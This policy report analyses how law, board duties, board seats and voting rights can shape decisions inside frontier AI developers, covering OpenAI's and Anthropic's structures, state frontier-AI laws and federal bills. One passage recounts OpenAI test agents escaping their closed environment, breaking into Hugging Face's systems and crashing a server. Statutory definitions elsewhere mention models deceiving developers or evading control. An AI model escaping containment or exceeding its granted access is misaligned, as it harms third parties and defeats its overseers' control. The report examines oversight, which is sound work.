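# How the state can control decisions inside frontier AI companies: regulation, board duties, board seats and voting rights

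## Who decides inside an AI company and where the law can reach

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five American companies matter most in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's AI business, xAI. Each decides largely for itself when to train a new model, when to let its own staff use it and when to sell it. Governments can legally influence those choices by regulating what the companies do, placing duties on directors and executives, making an agreement with a single company, or changing who holds the votes and the board seats. They can also use their emergency powers and their position as large customers. The effect of any of these measures depends on who makes the decisions now, which is determined by ordinary company law and some unusual corporate charters.

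### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders own a corporation's stock. They elect the directors, can usually remove them, and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document. The directors form the board, and the law gives the board, not the shareholders, authority over the business. Most directors have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, so they appoint officers, led by a chief executive, and delegate almost everything to them. Internal governance means the rules and bodies by which a company makes decisions.

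Even a shareholder with 60% of the votes therefore cannot order a company to cancel a product. But the shareholder can replace the directors, and the new directors can replace the chief executive or give them different instructions. A chief executive who knows this will usually do what the shareholder wants without being instructed.

Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its owners. Care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and loyalty requires them not to put their own or a third party's interests ahead of the company's. American courts rarely ask whether a decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors who were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, even if the result was a disaster. A board that holds back a model for six months at great expense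 is fairly safe if it can tie the delay to the company's long-run good, and a board that releases the model early is usually safe too.

Directors have reason to favor stockholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its own structure, notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors are often paid in stock. Customers and suppliers can at least bargain over price and terms, but people who never deal with the company and would suffer from an accident have no contract with it and no vote.

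### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those affected and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, states that the company's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity as a whole.

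This mainly protects directors who give up revenue for the sake of the purpose, because they can cite the statute. It does less to restrain a reckless board, because Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, gives the public no right to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic expected to charge, $2 million buys roughly 27,000 shares. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

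### Why so much depends on Delaware

Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, but California law does not govern how it elects directors. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a company could otherwise face conflicting demands from different states.

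In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on a California statute to demand a separate vote on a merger at a Delaware company with strong Californian ties. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the internal affairs doctrine and refused, holding that only Delaware law determined who could vote. California can still regulate what a Delaware-incorporated AI company does within California, including what it must test and disclose, but it has far less power to decide who sits on the company's board.

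Delaware's power over companies is limited because Congress can override state company law and companies can incorporate elsewhere. Congress used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting fraud, to require listed companies to staff their audit committees with independent directors. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. A single state that imposed demanding governance rules on AI developers would have to expect companies to reincorporate elsewhere.

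### The decisions at stake

The four decisions that matter most are starting a training run, using the model internally, releasing it, and changing the developer's safety framework. Starting a training run commits money and computing power, and creates the capability that everyone then has to manage. Internal use, when the company's engineers use the model for code or research, may begin months before any customer sees it. Changes to the safety framework are easier to overlook. This is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

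Company law gives all of these decisions to the board rather than shareholders. The board leaves most of them to officers, who leave many to staff. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how far below the board such decisions can be made. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, assembled the sequence from the company's disclosures. AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber tests three days later. No one had released anything, and it isn't publicly known whether any director heard of the problem in time.

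Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about releases in *Who Can Say No?*. They treat a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which have already made the outcome hard to avoid. They ask who inside a company can stop a system rather than only recommend stopping it, and they regard a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". This is a demanding and useful standard for judging the arrangements below.

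### OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors held the rest. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them, as *Not For Private Gain* noted.

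The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have nearly the same members. Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board and are observers on the Group's. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. The remaining directors sit on both boards, so when they supervise the company they are supervising themselves. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, as saying that for directors who hold both seats "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

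The process for releasing a model is fairly clear. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides. Kolter's committee can require changes or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power in an agreement with California's attorney general. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models, all without pushback from the company. It remains unknown when and why the committee intervened. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff.

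Control over the earlier decisions is harder to trace. OpenAI paused some training and testing in the summer of 2026, when a model called Astra came close to the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28. Its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers models in internal use. OpenAI had committed to review that framework at least yearly, but by September it had not revised it for 17 months. In May, it had published a second, narrower framework to satisfy regulators in California and the EU, but this one applies largely to models outside the company. No American law required an outsider to approve the delay or the new document.

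### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and its prospectus describes five classes of stock. Many technology companies separate voting rights from economic ownership, but few do so as thoroughly as Anthropic.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
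| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, lists its initial members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share decides almost everything put to a general shareholder vote, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. No founder controls it alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share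 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, and that the share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The share carries no economic rights, so the founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth in the company, could give away nearly all of it and still keep the vote.

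The trust picks four of the seven directors, so the general shareholder vote, which the founders control in practice, picks only three. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law, meaning that it exists to pursue a purpose and not to enrich beneficiaries. According to Anthropic, its trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. Under the 2023 terms, they serve for one year at a time and elect their successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one empty seat: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the trust to be a good governance body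 but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given the trustees' biographies.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Cory Weinberg reported in *The Information* in August 2026 that they attend many board meetings and give advice. The company must also warn them before certain major steps, including, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But to stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their four directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. In early October the trust's directors also lacked a majority, because one of their four seats was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

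In 2023 Anthropic added failsafes that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without its consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trust can restrain the founders only as long as the employees don't side with them.

Under Anthropic's 2025 safety framework, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead, while the board approved changes to the framework after consulting the trust. The prospectus is no more definite about who decides. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to send a dangerous release to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

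Some scholars doubt that guardians of this kind help at all. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people who guard a mission and answer to nobody could harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended (reported in Fortune, 2026). This worry applies more to Anthropic's trustees than to OpenAI's committee, whose members sit on a charity's board that state attorneys general can supervise.

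### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other three developers are part of ordinary for-profit corporations in which founders hold outsized voting power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026, as Weinberg reported. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, though neither is chief executive.

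The safety frameworks at Google DeepMind and Meta leave decisions with company staff. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team approves a release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Neither company has anything like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Meta's board could in theory overrule Zuckerberg on a release, but he can vote its members out.

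### When the board loses: November 2023

All of this describes formal power, which was not enough for OpenAI's board to remove Altman permanently. On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the right to do so, because the nonprofit controlled the company and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on its board. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to take them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Adam D'Angelo is the only one of them who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

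The directors had the votes, but they did not control the staff, money or computing power, without which the company would soon have collapsed. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, and the directors explained themselves so poorly that few people had a reason to take their side. A board that could point to a specific danger, or that had a government behind it, might fare better. Still, board seats give their holders only formal power, even when a state assigns them.

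### Three kinds of state intervention

A state can regulate conduct by requiring the company to test, report or refrain from certain actions, but this does not determine who makes the company's decisions. It can also place duties on directors and executives, making them personally accountable if they ignore a danger while leaving the same people in their posts. Or it can change who votes. Employees might gain the right to elect some directors (codetermination), the government might appoint a director, or the public might receive voting shares, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. The state might also hold a golden share, which carries a veto over listed decisions regardless of the share's economic size.

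Economists use the term residual control rights for the right to decide whatever law and contract have not settled in advance. Only a change in who votes transfers these rights. They cover a lot in AI, because legislators cannot list today the choices that a laboratory will face in two years. Voting is also where the internal affairs doctrine limits states most. California can regulate the conduct of any developer that does business there, but the voting rules, and the duties that directors owe to the company, come from Delaware or Texas unless Congress steps in. A procurement contract or a settlement with a single company can include any of these interventions, and the conditions that OpenAI accepted from two attorneys general include some of each.

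Three standards for comparing these measures recur in the debate. Efficiency is how much a measure improves decisions about risk relative to the money it costs, the delay it causes and the benefits lost. Freedom of association concerns how far a state may dictate who belongs to a private organisation, who runs it and who speaks for it. Legitimacy depends on whether the people who gain a say in these decisions have a claim to it that those affected could accept.

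## General regulation of what AI companies do and disclose

Conduct regulation can change a company's decisions without specifying who makes them. A fine makes one option more expensive. A duty to publish test results before a launch means that the company has to run the tests and cannot legally launch until it has the results. Regulation also gives some people inside the company more influence. Managers will find it harder to overrule an engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing if the engineer can show that launching without the tests is illegal rather than just imprudent, at least if the penalty is large enough to worry them.

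Three American states have passed laws that regulate frontier developers in this way. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, take effect on January 1, 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the states acted while the Trump administration was trying to dismantle rules it saw as obstacles in the race with China. Because developers sell the same models nationwide, the three laws in practice set a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

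### One model, from training to release

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their heavier duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU has no revenue test. It applies its strictest duties to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

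The developer needs no permission to start the training run. In Europe it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can fall due before training ends. The American states don't require notice of individual runs, but they do require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for and reduces that risk, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and governs all this internally. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon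 of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The company decides most of what goes into the framework, but it must then follow the text it publishes. A developer that promises a test and skips it has broken state law. It can still change the promise. The laws give it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so it can loosen a threshold before it publishes the reason.

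California and Illinois both address the internal use of models. Large developers must send the state's emergency services agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. California also requires the framework to cover the danger that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The EU AI Act is weaker on this point, because its duties mainly apply once a company places a model on the European market. The Code of Practice narrows the gap by committing its signatories to assess risks at set points during development. When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

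The American states require a transparency report before release that gives the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. In Europe, signatories of the Code send the Commission's AI Office a longer report arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable. None of these documents needs government approval before the model is released. In all three states, a developer that finds its model alarming can still release it if the developer reports this truthfully and follows its own framework. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

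Developers have to report critical safety incidents after release, and sometimes before it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists what counts in Illinois: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A similar event would probably count only under the clause on deception. The developer would be the first to judge whether that clause applied, so a law meant to give early warning could miss the most important warnings.

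| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for framework and audit | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice within two weeks |
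| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reports of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

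Fines can be much larger in Europe than in the three states. A developer with annual revenue of $100 billion would risk up to $3 billion in Europe and $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, a first violation in any of the three states costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, which gives people who suffer harm no right to sue. The state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity and the fear of stricter legislation. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, and can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the three state laws contains such powers.

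### What the Illinois auditors will look at

The Illinois law differs from the other two state laws mainly in requiring an annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor with demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act and any other material reasonably needed for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report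 within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. The audit is therefore limited, because a company that fully follows a weak framework should pass.

The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them the power to do so. This comes close to examining who inside the company can block a decision. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer, assigning oversight to the board or one of its committees, and writing procedures for escalating incidents. If companies follow this advice, the audit rule will have changed their internal governance without giving anyone a vote.

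Competent auditors may be scarce, because accounting firms know little about dangerous model capabilities and AI safety researchers know little about auditing. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Developers may need auditors well before 2028, because a White House body called the SI Force has told them to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

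### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Its oldest current proposal, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden so much state law. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. It covers risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan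 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a change from June.

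FRONTIER prescribes the least, with no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that examine developers. The government could still block a dangerous model, but no federal standard would define in advance what developers' models must achieve.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license, so a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it, and any delay or unresolved doubt would hold up the release. The state laws let a developer launch once it has filed its reports, and the authorities have to find a reason to object afterward. Independent verification organizations would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so licensing would be a smaller change now than a year ago.

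The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and comes closer than any other American bill to regulating the decision to train a model. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers would let CAISI forbid AI research that runs without human researchers.

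SAFE would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if the president signed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits.

All three are a long way from becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. SAFE exists only as a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. When they published an outline two weeks earlier, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff introduced MONITOR on December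 3, Targeted News Service reported. Unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Only SAFE has a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, since Obernolte has not put his name to the revised FRONTIER.

### Who should do the checking

In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for placing independent monitors inside the companies, calling this one of the most promising ideas. Schiff also welcomed the biggest developers' calls for regulation. It matters a good deal whether such monitors work for the state, a private verifier or the industry.

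Supporters of private verifiers emphasize speed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs FRONTIER, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that no legislature can write perfect rules for a technology so hard to measure. He wants verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results. But if developers choose their verifier, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one, as happened among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator can reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to companies or by withdrawing approval from lax verifiers.

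A government evaluator doesn't have to please the companies it tests, but it needs enough staff to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for approval before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute also suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. This seems right for the next few years, because five companies are too few to support a healthy market in verification, and a public team that sees all their models can compare them.

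Another proposal would require AI developers to join a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes violations. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets. The obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded largely by their fees. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can amend them and overturn FINRA's penalties.

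Such a body could pay industry salaries and revise a testing standard in weeks. Competitors risk an antitrust suit if they agree among themselves to delay their products, but a statutory body under federal supervision might be able to set a common limit with far less legal risk.

But FINRA can discipline one broker without threatening the rest of its members. In an AI body with five members, every rule would help some and hurt others, and all five might favor rules that a sixth company couldn't afford to meet. The SEC, whose expertise is in disclosure, knows very little about testing models for biological weapons knowledge, so it would struggle to notice a weak standard. Delegating oversight to industry has gone wrong in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress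 tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

Courts also limit the power of private regulators. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A self-regulatory organization for AI would likely face the same limit if it tried to shut a developer out of the market. Day to day, though, it would make decisions that each company now makes for itself, so the main effect of self-regulation would be to give developers a say in one another's decisions.

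### Objections to regulation, and how well the replies hold up

Critics of regulation often argue that the people who understand a new model best work for the company that built it, so a regulator who relies on their account may approve the wrong things or forbid harmless ones. California designed its law, SB 53, around this difficulty. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for it. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check what they disclose. Legislators can later use the evidence this produces to support stricter rules.

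The argument for starting with disclosure is good, but it assumes that the state can understand what it receives. The report's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. One author has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state can compete for such people, but it can't match the companies' salaries.

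Liability for the damage its model does gives a developer a reason to act on what it knows, even if no official knows it. SAFE includes this kind of liability, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties consequences. Liability works poorly for the worst cases, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its worth.

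Rules also become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may look sensible today but miss a dangerous model in two years, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A requirement to report whatever risks a company finds doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of forbidden features. SAFE instead lets an agency set and revise the standards. Companies would then be subject to rules that an official can change, and the official would need to be competent and hard to pressure.

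Emergency powers have a related weakness. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the shutdown powers now under discussion in California and Washington depend on someone being able to recognize an imminent catastrophe. A power to halt a model is of little use if nobody has decided what evidence justifies using it, or if nobody has ever rehearsed the halt.

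The most serious complaint about the existing laws is that companies write the rules they have to follow. OpenAI, for example, wrote its second, narrower framework to satisfy regulators. Companies also try to shape the statutes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers to be much weaker than FRONTIER. He thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

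Defenders of SB 53 rightly reply that a company's self-written rules are still rules once the law makes them binding. This matters most for a company that means well but comes under commercial pressure. It does nothing about a company that promises little, which is a problem only an outside standard can address. California seems to agree, since in November 2026 it released recommendations for baseline standards that the state would set.

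### Is regulation the least intrusive route?

Regulation is seen as milder than appointing a government director because it leaves shareholders their votes and directors their seats. SB 53 is indeed mild. It requires developers to publish some documents and file others, but otherwise lets them operate as before.

Under the newer bills, an evaluator (SAFE) or a licensing authority (MONITOR) would have more influence over a particular model than a state-appointed director with one of seven board seats. The director would read what management sends to the board and lose any vote in which the other six agree. Decisions about internal use may never reach the board. No rule required a board vote before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July 2026, for example. The SAFE evaluator would work on site, test the model before the company's own engineers could rely on it, and report to a department that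 can block its release. The MONITOR licensing authority could keep the product off the market by not approving it.

American regulators already station officials inside some of the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and federal examiners have desks in the largest banks. Their presence doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them. A resident evaluator at an AI company who had access but no power to halt work would intrude a good deal and might achieve little.

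An evaluator, however, can act only on the matters that the statute lists, while a director votes on whatever comes before the board, including the budget, a merger and the choice of chief executive. A director also doesn't have to give reasons for a vote, whereas a federal agency generally has to justify its orders, and the company can challenge them in court. A strict regulator therefore has more control over safety, but a minority director has some influence over a much wider range of decisions.

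## Legal duties for boards and named executives

A state can leave an AI company's owners, directors and executives in place and hold them personally responsible for what they fail to oversee. A director who ignores a danger might have to pay damages, and an executive who signs a false statement might go to prison. Delaware already imposes a weak duty of this kind on every board. US and UK legislators created stronger duties for accounting and banking after scandals in both industries, and these are the obvious models for AI.

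### Delaware's duty to monitor

Delaware law requires a board to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose staff had paid doctors for referrals. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have a system and consciously ignore it. A board that made an honest attempt to monitor those risks has met the duty, even if its system missed a disaster.

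Failing to make the attempt counts as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but no company can excuse bad faith. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, which depends on their state of mind and is much harder to prove than that they did a poor job.

Only a shareholder can bring the claim, and only on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so people injured by its product get nothing from the suit. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, the shareholder first has to give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could judge the matter impartially. The shareholder can't question witnesses at this stage, but can inspect company records before suing. In 2025 Delaware limited this right mostly to formal documents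 such as minutes and board papers. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies bar such suits by anyone who holds less than a set share of the stock, which can be as high as 3%.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, have a duty to monitor, but only within their own area of responsibility. A head of safety who saw a serious warning and deliberately kept it from the board could be personally liable.

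### Ice cream and listeria

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine applied the duty to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products spread listeria in 2015, killing three people. The company recalled everything it made, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept new investment on poor terms. The Delaware Supreme Court was deciding whether the suit could go ahead, so it took the shareholder's account of the facts as true.

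By that account, inspectors had been finding hygiene problems since 2009, and the company got ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes for 2014 contain no mention of listeria. In September 2014 an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Texas officials notified the company of positive samples on February 13, 2015, and the board met six days later but didn't discuss them. The directors took up the subject only after the first recall, and then left the response to management.

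The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food safety rules, written safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. Strine replied that these were steps taken by managers and didn't show that the board had met its own duty. Blue Bell sold essentially one product, so food safety was "mission critical", yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court let the suit proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

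The shareholder nearly lost because the lower court found reason to doubt the impartiality of only seven directors, and the case required eight. The Supreme Court found reason to doubt an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his whole career to the chief executive's family.

A frontier developer resembles Blue Bell in some ways. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell depends on a few models. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under *Marchand*, filing the reports that California requires would not by itself prove that a developer's board was paying attention.

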